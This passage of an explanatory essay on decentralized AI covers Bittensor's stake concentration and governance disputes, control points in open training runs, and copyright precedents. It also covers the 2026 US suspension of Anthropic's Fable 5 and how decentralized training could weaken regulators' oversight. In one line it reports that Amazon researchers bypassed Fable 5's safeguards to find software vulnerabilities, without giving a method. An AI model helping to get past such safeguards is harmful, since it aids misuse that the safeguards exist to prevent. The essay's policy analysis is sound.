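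Empty wallets inflate these numbers, because most of the wallets belonged to miners, who can work without holding much stake. Counting only validators gives a fairer measure of who controls the scoring. Stake was still very concentrated among them, with the top 1 percent holding 66 percent in the median subnet.

Lui and Sun also measure concentration by adding up the squares of everyone's shares, as economists do for markets. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal holders who would produce the same concentration. For validators, the median across subnets is about 17. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated, though the decline with age levelled off after about six months.

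On Bittensor, rewards followed stake more closely than they followed performance. For validators, rewards had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95 with stake and about 0.50 with performance. Some of this is deliberate, because Bittensor bases validators' pay partly on stake. Also, "performance" here means agreement with other validators, who can all be wrong.

Miners' rewards also tracked their stake more closely than their trust scores. But Bittensor normally adds miners' earnings to their stake, so the correlation could mean either that large stakes raised earnings or that high earnings built up large stakes.

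One remedy Lui and Sun propose is to cap the stake that counts for each wallet at the 88th percentile, so that it would take more wallets to form a majority. A large holder could split its stake among several wallets, so the cap would mainly add the price of registering more validators to the cost of control.

The study's data end just before Bittensor's February 2025 redesign, and its authors work for a competitor. In *State of Bittensor*, a newer report from the trading firm FalconX, Gaspar writes that the top 20 to 50 holders own most of the circulating tokens in many subnets as of May 2026. In more than a third of subnets, the top 20 holders accounted for most of a week's trading. Gaspar owns the company that supplied the data and stands to benefit from interest in Bittensor, which makes these unflattering figures more credible.

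These figures count holders of subnet tokens, while Lui and Sun counted stake by wallet, so we can't compare them to tell whether concentration rose or fell after the redesign. They suggest that a few holders still had most of the control after it. Before the redesign, the 64 largest validators decided which subnets got paid. Now anyone can take part by buying tokens, but only 21 percent of Bittensor's main token, TAO, was staked to particular subnets in May 2026.

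### The April 2026 dispute

On 9 April 2026, Sam Dare, the founder of Covenant AI, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor, where it ran three subnets, including the one that had trained Covenant-72B. Dare had earlier worked at the Opentensor Foundation, the organization behind Bittensor. He accused its co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of running "decentralization theatre". The Block and TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* report how Steeves answered each charge.

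| Dare's accusation | Steeves's answer |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets | He can't suspend emissions. He sold some of his tokens in the three subnets because they weren't running, and any holder's sale has the same effect |
| He took away Covenant's power to moderate its own channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, then restored the ability. Dare remained a moderator |
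| He declared Covenant's infrastructure obsolete without any process | He isn't sure what this means. Dare closed down his own channel |
| He timed large, visible token sales to put pressure on Covenant | The sales came to less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and he has the same right to trade as anyone |
| He controls the group of three that approves upgrades | No answer in his first replies |

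Gaspar explains that since November 2025 a subnet's emissions had depended on its net inflow of TAO. A large holder can therefore reduce a subnet's income by selling, without any special privilege. Steeves could be right that he has no switch over emissions, even if Dare is also right that Steeves's actions cut Covenant's income.

Steeves also justified his sales by saying that the subnets were destroying nearly all of their miners' rewards. That was common at the time. In mid-April, 67 of Bittensor's 128 subnets were destroying at least 99 percent of their miners' rewards.

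Dare's token sales weakened his position. Within hours of the announcement, he sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million. The prices of Covenant's subnet tokens fell by as much as 40 percent almost at once, costing people who had invested in his work. TAO Daily, a Bittensor community outlet, also quotes another subnet's owner, who says that Steeves built the first versions of two of the subnets and gave them to Dare. None of this affects whether the complaint about governance was true.

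The same day, a new website called Tao Papers published evidence that is more serious, if it holds up. According to Unchained, the site claims that 38 of 41 network upgrades since 2023 came from infrastructure that Steeves controlled, and that the other two key holders signed within minutes and without public discussion. The claim rests on documents from anonymous whistleblowers. Gaspar writes that Steeves dispelled many of Dare's allegations, but a denial of power over emissions doesn't settle who approves upgrades.

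### Three keys and a voting system that hasn't arrived

Bittensor's own documents confirm part of what Dare alleged. The Opentensor Foundation appointed three people, known as the Triumvirate, who each hold a key, and any two of them can change the network's rules. In April 2026, Bittensor's developer documentation called this a "centralized model" that was useful for getting started but needed to be replaced. Bittensor's *Governance* adds that there is no voting on the blockchain, because the developers removed an earlier system in which large stakeholders voted.

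According to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search*, Steeves stepped down as the foundation's chief executive in February, two months before the dispute, and admitted that the blockchain wasn't fully decentralized, since the foundation still paid for infrastructure and ran key machines. So Dare was right that a few people can change Bittensor. The public documents don't show whether Steeves controls the other two keys.

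Steeves's first response was to change who can own a subnet. Ownership had been permanent, so Covenant kept collecting the owner's 18 percent of emissions after it left, according to TAO Daily's *Bittensor community presses Const on the conviction upgrade*. ("Const" is Steeves's online name.) Under the new system, holders lock up tokens to support a candidate. The candidate's score, called conviction, depends on how many tokens supporters lock and for how long. A candidate with a high enough score can take the subnet from its owner. Steeves proposed using the system first on Covenant's three subnets.

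The rules for subnet takeovers kept changing, and each change could decide who owns a valuable subnet. Locking went live in May without affecting ownership, according to TAO Daily's *Conviction Finally Started Shipping*. The plan then was to allow takeovers at 10 percent conviction in subnets more than a year old. Bittensor's *Releases* lists ownership by conviction in July and an 18 percent threshold in August. The August change also made takeovers expensive again, after an earlier upgrade that month had made them cheaper.

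Locked tokens give holders no say over Bittensor's core software, which passed to a single new organization, Latent 11, in April. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) compares this with Polkadot, another blockchain, where one company's dominance over the software caused problems that took years to undo. It also cites Sui, whose developers kept tight control, released features faster and had no governance crisis.

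A voting system for the network itself has been designed but was still not running in August. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* describes how a change would pass:

1. One of up to 20 appointed proposers submits it.
2. The Triumvirate has seven days to vote, and two of its three members must approve.
3. Up to 32 reviewers, half of them leading subnet owners and half large stakeholders, have one to two days to object.
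4. The change takes effect unless at least 51 percent of the reviewers vote against it.

With all 32 seats filled, a technical proposal would pass unless 17 people read and rejected it within two days. The Triumvirate could no longer act alone but would keep a veto over every proposal. Until the reviewers are in place, the second stage adds no check.

TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reports that in May, Steeves presented a plan to dissolve the foundation and promised the voting system for the summer. Bittensor's list of releases, which runs through October, doesn't include the voting system. Gaspar gives a target of the end of 2026 for full decentralization. The delay may be sensible, since a mistake in the voting system could give an attacker control of the network, but the people asked to give up control also decide when to do so.

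### The central points in open training runs

A training run needs less governance than a blockchain, but it still has to keep saboteurs out. A program called the Authorizer did this for Pluralis-8B. Avraham and colleagues describe it as "a single admission and trust authority".

A machine that wants to join first contacts the Authorizer, which checks the machine's memory and connection, its owner's identity and whether it runs unmodified software. If the machine passes, the Authorizer assigns it to one stage of the model and puts it in a queue. The machine downloads that stage while it waits. When its turn comes, the Authorizer admits it and gives it a signed digital pass. When two machines connect, each checks the other's pass using the Authorizer's public key, without contacting the Authorizer.

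The central service stays out of the training itself, so a brief outage need not stop the run. But contributors' passes expire quickly, and Pluralis can remove anyone by refusing to renew theirs. It can also change the admission rules during the run. If it decided to exclude a country, for example, contributors there would have no one to appeal to.

Avraham and colleagues want the protocol to eventually work without a central coordinator. Cryptographers already know how to split the signing key so that, say, five of nine holders must approve each pass. It would be much harder to choose nine holders whom everyone trusts and who don't all work for Pluralis.

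Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant-72B run, but a validator chose whose work counted, as Import AI notes. Participants exchanged their pseudo-gradients through storage accounts at Cloudflare, a large cloud company, so each participant could upload once instead of sending the same data to 19 others. But if Cloudflare had closed the accounts, the run would have stopped until the organizers found another storage company.

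A storage company is fairly easy to replace, and so is a validator if its code is public, but the organizers' skills are harder to replace. Covenant's code remained available after the company left Bittensor, and others took over its main subnet. By May they had begun training a model with 1 billion weights, compared with 72 billion in Covenant-72B.

In both runs, the organizers also chose the training text and the model's design, and contributors could either accept those choices or not take part.

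### Who decides how a shared model behaves?

Somebody also has to decide whether the finished assistant will discuss weapons and how it will handle politics. If the weights are public, these decisions affect only the official version, since people can retrain their own copies. They apply to everyone who uses the model if nobody can copy it, as in Pluralis's plan for charging customers.

Blockchain projects usually propose voting by tokens. Creating fake accounts then gives no one extra votes, because 100 tokens split among ten accounts still give 100 votes. But a few holders end up with most of the votes. In 2022 the research firm Chainalysis found that in ten large organizations governed by tokens, less than 1 percent of holders had 90 percent of the voting power.

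Turnout is also low, because studying a proposal takes time and a small holder's vote will almost never change the result. Uniswap, a currency exchange that runs on a blockchain, requires 40 million votes in favor, or 4 percent of its tokens, to pass a proposal. Its first proposal, in October 2020, was to lower that requirement. Nearly everyone who voted was in favor, but it fell about 400,000 votes short. If the holders of only 8 percent of tokens vote, those with just over 4 percent can decide for everyone.

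Many networks let token holders delegate their votes to a representative, which saves them time but makes them depend on that representative. On Cardano, a blockchain with elected representatives, two connected representatives, EMURGO and Yoroi, held votes for 601 million tokens in November 2026. DRepTalk's *EMURGO and Yoroi plan to deregister as DReps on 30 November* reports that both planned to abstain on most spending requests for the rest of their term and then step down. Holders who had delegated to them and didn't notice would have had no say in those decisions.

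Exchanges can also vote with their customers' tokens. In 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem, a blockchain social network, and fell out with the people its users had elected to run it. Three exchanges helped vote those people out, using tokens that customers had deposited. The ousted group copied the blockchain, left out Sun's tokens and continued as Hive. Bittensor faces a similar risk because the exchange Kraken was the second-largest validator on its root network, where about half of all TAO was staked in May 2026.

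Token voting has a further flaw as a way to decide how an AI behaves, and higher turnout wouldn't fix it. Token holders want the token's price to rise, but a schoolteacher who uses the model, or someone harassed with its help, may own no tokens and so have no vote.

Giving each person one vote would include ordinary users, but the network has to verify that each voter is a different person. Debian, a volunteer project that has produced a free operating system since 1993, does this through a membership process that often takes months, in which applicants prove their identity to existing members and show their work. Each of the roughly 1,000 members has one vote, and about a third of them voted in the 2024 leadership election, which would be high turnout for token holders. But the method suits a community of experts better than a service with millions of users, and it excludes everyone who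 only uses the product.

Inviting a sample of the public avoids both problems. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the result. The participants didn't need tokens or technical knowledge, and fake accounts were less of a threat because the organizers recruited the sample. But the organizers also chose the country and the questions, and Anthropic could have ignored the outcome. A decentralized network could adopt the method only if somebody had the authority to run the process and carry out its decisions.

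A foundation could control a decentralized network. It would be a legal body that holds the trademark, employs the developers and has a duty to serve a stated purpose. It can act quickly, sign contracts and be held accountable in court. Mastodon has chosen this structure. Its founder, Eugen Rochko, stepped down as chief executive in November 2025 and agreed to transfer the trademark to a nonprofit.

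A foundation's independence depends on its board and its funding. A foundation appointed the people who hold Bittensor's three keys. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal authority when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board's legal authority gave it little control without the staff and computing resources, and a foundation that depended on one large donor for its chips could end up in the same position.

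Members can also avoid making some decisions together. The AI Alliance's Project Tapestry would let each institution build its own version from a jointly trained base model, so a hospital in India and a university in France wouldn't have to agree on what the model should refuse. They would still have to agree on the training text and the budget, but committees are more used to deciding such things.

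The ability to leave with a copy limits what any of these bodies can do. Steem's users left with a copy of their blockchain, and anyone can keep using Covenant-72B whatever happens to the company. Pluralis's design prevents the model from being copied, so a minority that left a network built on it would have to start again with an older or weaker model. Whoever held a majority of the votes in that network would have much the same power over the model as a company's management.

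## Law and political shocks

Outsiders can also control a network if they can find somebody to sue or give orders to. Film and record companies found such people in every generation of file sharing, although each new design left fewer of them.

### What the file-sharing cases turned on

Record companies sued Napster in December 1999. Napster relied on a 1984 Supreme Court ruling about Sony's video recorders. The Court had held that selling a device doesn't make a company liable for its customers' illegal copying if the device also has substantial lawful uses.

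A federal appeals court largely rejected this defense in February 2001. Sony had no further contact with a recorder after selling it, but every Napster search went through Napster's index. Record companies had told Napster about specific pirated songs, and it could have removed them from the index. The case therefore depended on what Napster knew and what it could control. Napster then built a filter that it said caught more than 99 percent of the listed songs. The trial judge ordered it to stay offline until it could catch all of them, and the service never reopened.

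Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-sharing programs that, like Gnutella, worked without a company index. Two lower courts ruled for the companies because they could not see or stop a particular transfer. In June 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned those rulings. It held that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting copyright infringement, which lawyers call inducement, is liable for the infringement that follows. Both companies had courted Napster's former users, made no attempt to filter out pirated files, and sold advertising that earned more as copying grew. The Court added that failing to filter would not have made them liable by itself. Grokster closed that November and agreed to pay $50 million.

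Film studios targeted the websites that listed pirated BitTorrent files. They did not sue BitTorrent's inventor, Bram Cohen, who had not built his business on piracy. Suprnova closed in December 2004 under legal pressure. In 2009 a Swedish court convicted four men behind The Pirate Bay of assisting infringement, but the site stayed online. In 2013 a US appeals court applied the Grokster rule to isoHunt, whose owner had encouraged users to upload and download pirated films, and the site shut down that year. Studios also sued users, whose internet addresses are visible to everyone sharing the same file. The makers of one film, *The Hurt Locker*, pursued almost 25,000 addresses in a single case.

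The BitTorrent protocol survived all this because no court could shut it down. But its users lost their most convenient websites, and some users received demands for money.

In decentralized AI, a website that answers questions with a model sees each request and can refuse it, much as Napster could block a song. A company that publishes a model's weights can't see what people do with them, so a court might look at how it advertised the model, as in Grokster. Pluralis can exclude any contributor from its training runs, so a judge could order it to exclude one. These precedents come from copyright law, though, and courts may treat other harms differently.

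Contributors to training may also face legal risk. In a run like Covenant-72B, each participant copies training text onto its own machines. If a court ruled this copying unlawful, participants would be in much the same position as BitTorrent's users. Someone who only runs the finished model would not have copied the text.

### What happened in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government sent the company an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the Commerce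 Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It disputed the order but supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process.

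On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a limited set of US users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls after the suspension ended. OpenAI had also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to secure its own AI.

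### Token prices rose, but did anyone switch?

The episode illustrated the argument for decentralized AI well. Jake Brukhman of CoinFund pointed out that an order to one company had caused a nearly global shutdown. Traders agreed at first. The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI* reports that Bittensor's token, TAO, rose by as much as 30 percent within 12 hours and about 39 percent over the following days, to nearly $283. By 18 June it had fallen to about $236, still up 11 percent on the week. Akash's token had gained 18 percent, while bitcoin had slipped slightly.

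The gains didn't last. TAO lost 20.5 percent over June as a whole, which CF Benchmarks (2026) attributes to a general retreat from risky investments. Some of those who cited the shutdown as a reason to consider Bittensor also had a stake in it. The asset manager Grayscale made that case to its clients, and its *Bittensor on the Eve of the First Halving* describes plans for an investment trust that holds TAO.

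A higher price gives Bittensor's miners more money for machines while it lasts, but it doesn't show that anyone sent them more questions.

The best public evidence on where users went comes from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to hundreds of models through one interface. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) compares OpenRouter's traffic before and during the suspension, counting only the text that users sent.

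| Week in June 2026 | Total, in word fragments | Anthropic's share | Z.ai's GLM models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 (before Fable 5) | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 0% |
| 9–15 (release and suspension) | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 0% |
| 16–22 | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 6.7% |

According to the analysis, GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai, took the share that Anthropic lost. I doubt the shift was that simple. Anthropic's traffic was 5.6 trillion word fragments in the last of these weeks, up from about 4.6 trillion in the week before Fable 5 came out, so most of its customers evidently kept using its other models. The zeros for GLM must also be wrong, because the same analysis shows an older GLM model handling about 63 billion fragments a day in early June, almost 2 percent of the total.

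Z.ai also released a strong new model, GLM-5.2, within days of the order. Chen and Soni report that it came close to leading American models at a fraction of the cost, which would have attracted developers anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that week that Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on OpenRouter. The figures therefore can't show how much of GLM's growth came from the suspension.

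Even if all of it did, users moved from one company's models to another's. Anyone can download GLM-5.2's weights, which protects users if Z.ai withdraws the model, but the people counted in these figures reached it through OpenRouter, a central service.

Figures for blockchain-based services are scarcer. EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026) reports that the seven providers handled 7.5 times as much text in October as in January. OpenRouter's volume grew almost 25-fold over the same period, to 790 trillion word fragments in October, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). The seven providers' combined volume therefore fell from about 3 percent of OpenRouter's in January to 0.9 percent in October. Some of the providers' volume may not have gone through OpenRouter,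 so these percentages only compare growth.

"Crypto-native" services are also not necessarily decentralized. Venice, the largest of the seven, which handled 87 billion fragments a day, is a company's app for using existing models privately.

Neither set of figures isolates June, so any effect of the suspension on decentralized AI is unknown. It would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary swings in use. Earlier in the year, the number of fragments processed by Chutes, a service on Bittensor, fell by 45 percent over six weeks. Agar (2026) acknowledged this drop in *From Volume to Value* and attributed it to a move towards more valuable work, with revenue down by only a quarter.

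Anthropic's customers could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's without giving up an audience, unlike people who wanted to leave Twitter after its sale. Decentralized networks had no model comparable to Fable 5. Jesus Rodriguez, founder of the crypto data firm Sentora, told The Defiant that the quality gap between decentralized and centralized models had widened. Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly expects crypto to help people use existing open-weight models privately and cheaply, rather than to train new ones.

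Qureshi also worries about what happens if nobody can switch off a dangerous model. He compared Mythos to a bazooka and said he didn't want North Korea to have it.

### Why oversight depends on large data centers

The US government could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because one company ran it. Many proposals for overseeing AI would give governments similar leverage over training, which depends on officials being able to see where training happens.

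Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) explain in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* why AI training is easier to regulate when it is concentrated. The largest training runs draw more than 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households. They have traditionally taken place in large data centers that are hard to overlook and belong to a few companies. Once officials know who owns a data center, they know whom to ask for safety tests or order to stop training.

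Regulators can also use training computation as a rough measure of a model's abilities before anyone has tested it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing that risk.

In 2025, Kryś and colleagues distinguished distributed training from decentralized training. In distributed training, one company links several of its own data centers, so a regulator still has one owner to deal with. In decentralized training, many owners contribute machines and no central organization coordinates them. No project had fully achieved decentralized training at the time, and Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B still depended on their organizers.

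A fully decentralized training run would have no obvious person or company to notify a regulator, answer for the model or stop the training. If the machines were in a dozen countries, each government could give orders only to the owners in its jurisdiction. A computing threshold would also be harder to apply, because someone would have to add up many owners' contributions to know whether the run had crossed it.

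Running the finished model could also become harder to oversee. Kryś and colleagues note that a powerful model can still be partly controlled after its weights are published, because serving it to many people takes expensive chips, most of them in data centers. If a peer-to-peer network could serve the model instead, governments would lose this point of intervention as well.

Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain useful and the big companies to stay ahead, because a large training run still needs many chips, wherever they are located.

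### Is this a problem yet?

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* argues that governments can still keep track of frontier training runs. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing, say that only about a dozen companies own enough data-center capacity for such a run, even one spread over many sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of computing. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, considered it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers.

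The 2026 training runs support this view on scale. Strangers can now train a model with 72 billion weights, about seven times the size of the largest example Transformer mentions, but the gap to frontier models has widened in the meantime.

Transformer's main reservation is that reinforcement learning, which suits scattered machines better, may make up a growing share of a model's training. That could reduce the need for huge sites or special fiber connections. Erdil cautioned that researchers didn't yet understand reinforcement learning well.

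A training run over the internet can matter to regulators even if it is behind the frontier, because legal thresholds stay fixed until lawmakers change them. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Another year of the 20-fold annual growth seen before 2026 would bring such a run almost to the threshold, and legislators can take longer than a year to agree on a rule.

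Kryś and colleagues want governments and researchers to prepare now, because interest in decentralized training could grow as suddenly as interest in blockchains once did. They call for better ways to recognize large training runs that involve several computing providers, and for an estimate of how much computing power volunteers and small data centers could pool. They also suggest giving more weight to chips' memory and networking equipment in export controls, and they support research on how society can withstand the spread of powerful AI.

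I think lawmakers could usefully decide now who is responsible for a model that many people trained together. Every large training run over the internet so far has had an organizer whom a regulator could contact. Giving that organizer clear duties would require no new technology, though heavy duties could drive away small projects while having little effect on a large company.

Overly strict rules would also sacrifice benefits of decentralized training, which could reduce the concentration of power and let hospitals or governments contribute to a model without handing over their data. Kryś and colleagues take these benefits seriously but take no position on whether decentralized training is good overall. They propose judging it by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do. By that standard, Covenant-72B is a minor concern because anyone could already download a more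 capable model.

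## Decentralized systems that lasted, and open-weight models

Email, the web, Linux, Wikipedia and Bitcoin are all decentralized in some respect, and all have lasted more than 17 years, so network effects and the work of running servers don't defeat every decentralized project. We can't estimate how often such projects succeed from famous successes like these or famous disappointments like Diaspora and Golem. But the five that lasted had advantages that Diaspora lacked.

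| System | Began before a dominant rival | Work divides into small pieces | Low cost of joining | Company funding | Offered something companies could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email (1971) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Web (1991) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linux (1991) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wikipedia (2001) | No | Yes | Yes | At first | No |
| Bitcoin (2009) | Yes | Yes | Yes, at first | No | Yes |
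| Diaspora (2010) | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |

### Email and the web started early

When Ray Tomlinson sent the first email between two computers in 1971, email didn't have to win users from a company that already had millions of them. Companies later sold closed services such as MCI Mail and CompuServe, but each had only a small share of mail users, and in 1989 both began exchanging messages with the internet. MCI Mail's customers could then write to people at universities without changing accounts. Diaspora's users, by contrast, never got a comparable way to reach their friends on Facebook.

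The Knight First Amendment Institute treats email as a model for social networks because people can choose among competing providers and still write to everyone. It thinks decentralized platforms will probably need a similar connection to the big platforms before they can spread widely, and that governments may have to require that connection.

Spam later drove many organizations to large email providers, since messages from small, unfamiliar servers often end up in spam folders. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu et al., 2021) found that Google handled mail for more than a quarter of popular website domains and Microsoft for about a tenth. Even people who run their own servers can't avoid these companies. Benjamin Mako Hill, who had run his own for almost 15 years, calculated in 2014 that Google had delivered 57 percent of the messages he replied to in 2013. But people who own their domain name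 can still change providers and keep their address.

The web also had little to displace. A page was useful as soon as one person read it, and readers didn't have to give up older systems such as Gopher, because early browsers could open files from those too. In early 1993 the University of Minnesota announced fees for some uses of its Gopher software. That April, the physics laboratory CERN released the web's code for anyone to use for free.

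Anyone can still publish a website, but many sites rely on the same few companies to deliver them. Cloudflare handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, and when its network failed on 18 November 2025, people couldn't reach services including ChatGPT and X.

An early start isn't enough by itself. Usenet, a network of discussion groups, began in 1980 with no large rival, but most of its conversations eventually moved to websites run by companies.

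### Linux and Wikipedia could use small contributions

Linus Torvalds released Linux in 1991, when companies already sold several versions of Unix, a similar operating system. A programmer who wanted a printer to work could write the missing software, test it alone and send it in, and everyone with that printer benefited. Diaspora's volunteers could improve its software in the same way, but they couldn't bring its users' friends onto the network.

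Linux's license lets anyone use and change the code, but anyone who distributes a modified version must share its source code. Companies could therefore invest in Linux without worrying that a competitor would turn the shared work into a closed product. IBM promised to spend $1 billion on it in 2001. By 2017, unpaid developers contributed only about 8 percent of the changes to Linux's core, according to the Linux Foundation. Linux now runs all 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers but only a few percent of desktop computers, where Windows has more programs and comes preinstalled.

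Torvalds and a group of maintainers decide which changes go into the official Linux kernel. In October 2024 they removed about a dozen Russians from the list of maintainers because of sanctions. Those developers could still copy the code and develop their own version, but they could not make others adopt it.

Wikipedia grew out of Nupedia, where experts wrote articles and each one went through a long review. Nupedia finished about 20 articles in its first year. Wikipedia let anyone edit a page immediately and had about 20,000 articles by the end of 2001. Someone could help Wikipedia by correcting a date in less than a minute, while a machine that joined the Pluralis-8B training run needed almost seven hours to catch up before its work counted.

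Free riding does Wikipedia little harm, because a reader who never edits takes nothing away from other readers. Readers do add to the cost of the servers, which belong to the Wikimedia Foundation, an organization that spends well over $150 million a year, mostly from donations. Although thousands of people write and govern the encyclopedia, the foundation alone hosts it.

Wikipedia's editors can also copy its articles and start a rival encyclopedia. Many of the Spanish edition's contributors did this at the University of Seville in 2002 because they feared that Wikipedia would introduce advertising. Their encyclopedia was larger for a while, but the Spanish Wikipedia later overtook it. Wikipedia never introduced advertising.

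### Bitcoin's token was the product

Bitcoin offered payments that no company could block. Earlier digital money had depended on a company. The business of one of these currencies, e-gold, collapsed after US prosecutors charged its operators in 2007, but Bitcoin had no operator to charge. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks in December 2010, and WikiLeaks began accepting bitcoin the following June.

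Bitcoin pays its miners mostly in new coins, about 450 a day since April 2024, much as Filecoin pays for storage. But the storage Filecoin subsidizes still needs customers. Bitcoin didn't need a second group of customers to make its subsidy worthwhile, because people who buy bitcoin mostly want the coin itself.

Mining has become concentrated even though many people own the machines. The network rewards one miner about every ten minutes. A miner with one hundred-thousandth of the total computing power would wait

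100,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 1.9 years

for an average reward. To get a steadier income, miners join pools that combine their work and divide the rewards. The pool's operator usually decides which transactions to include.

In June 2014 one pool, GHash.io, briefly had more than half of Bitcoin's computing power, enough to block other people's transactions. Some miners left, and the pool promised to stay below 40 percent. In April 2025 the developer known as 0xB10C estimated that six pools were producing more than 95 percent of blocks, if smaller pools that seemed to be using a larger pool's blocks were counted as part of that pool. Miners can still switch pools within minutes, which limits what an operator can do without losing them.

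### How far open-weight models trail

The open models that most people use come from companies that publish the weights, not from training runs spread across computers on the internet. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, 39 times as many as Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since reached 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

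These numbers depend on when the gap is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day each day since. Among earlier models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95, so the gap at release isn't clearly shrinking. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

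The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026 the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, while the best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place GLM-5.3 between GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April, or six to seven months behind closed models. Some scores rest on only a few tests, and the comparison predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

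The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar gap in its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two slightly older open models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

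Published tests may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train their models on public questions, even by accident.

The leading open-weight models are also too big for most people to run. At half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 44 gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Most people therefore use such models through a hosting company. They can choose among several hosts, as they can with email, and no host can stop others from running the model.

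Smaller models can run on home computers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best model for a single graphics card was 23 points below the leading model on a widely used index, while the best model for a single server was 10 points below. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models for consumer graphics cards took a year or less to match the performance of frontier models.

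### Why companies give their models away

Moonshot had too few chips to serve everyone who wanted Kimi K3. Krywko (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling the model in July 2026, but still planned to release the weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that releasing the weights let Moonshot spread the model using computing power that other companies had paid for. This was more attractive because US export controls had made chips scarce for Chinese companies. Moonshot could still sell its own subscriptions and developer access.

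But Moonshot earns almost nothing when others host its model. The investment bank Goldman Sachs has suggested that Chinese developers charge cloud platforms for hosting (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). Some licenses already make this possible. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open OLMo models, lists examples in his lecture *Open Language Models* (2026). A company that sells access to Kimi K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June under terms that allow almost any use, but the terms for GLM-5.3, released in August, require a security review for companies above $10 billion.

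Nvidia has a different reason to pay for open models. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, explains that the chipmaker doesn't want a few big AI companies to dominate, because such customers could design their own chips and cut its profits. Lambert also calls open models one of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's more ambitious bets and thinks the funding would very likely end without him, which would mean that American open models depend heavily on one person's enthusiasm.

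These motives can change, and they differ from IBM's reasons for funding Linux. IBM needed a working operating system for the computers and services it sold. Moonshot needs hosts mainly while it is short of chips, so it might keep a future model private if it could serve everyone itself.

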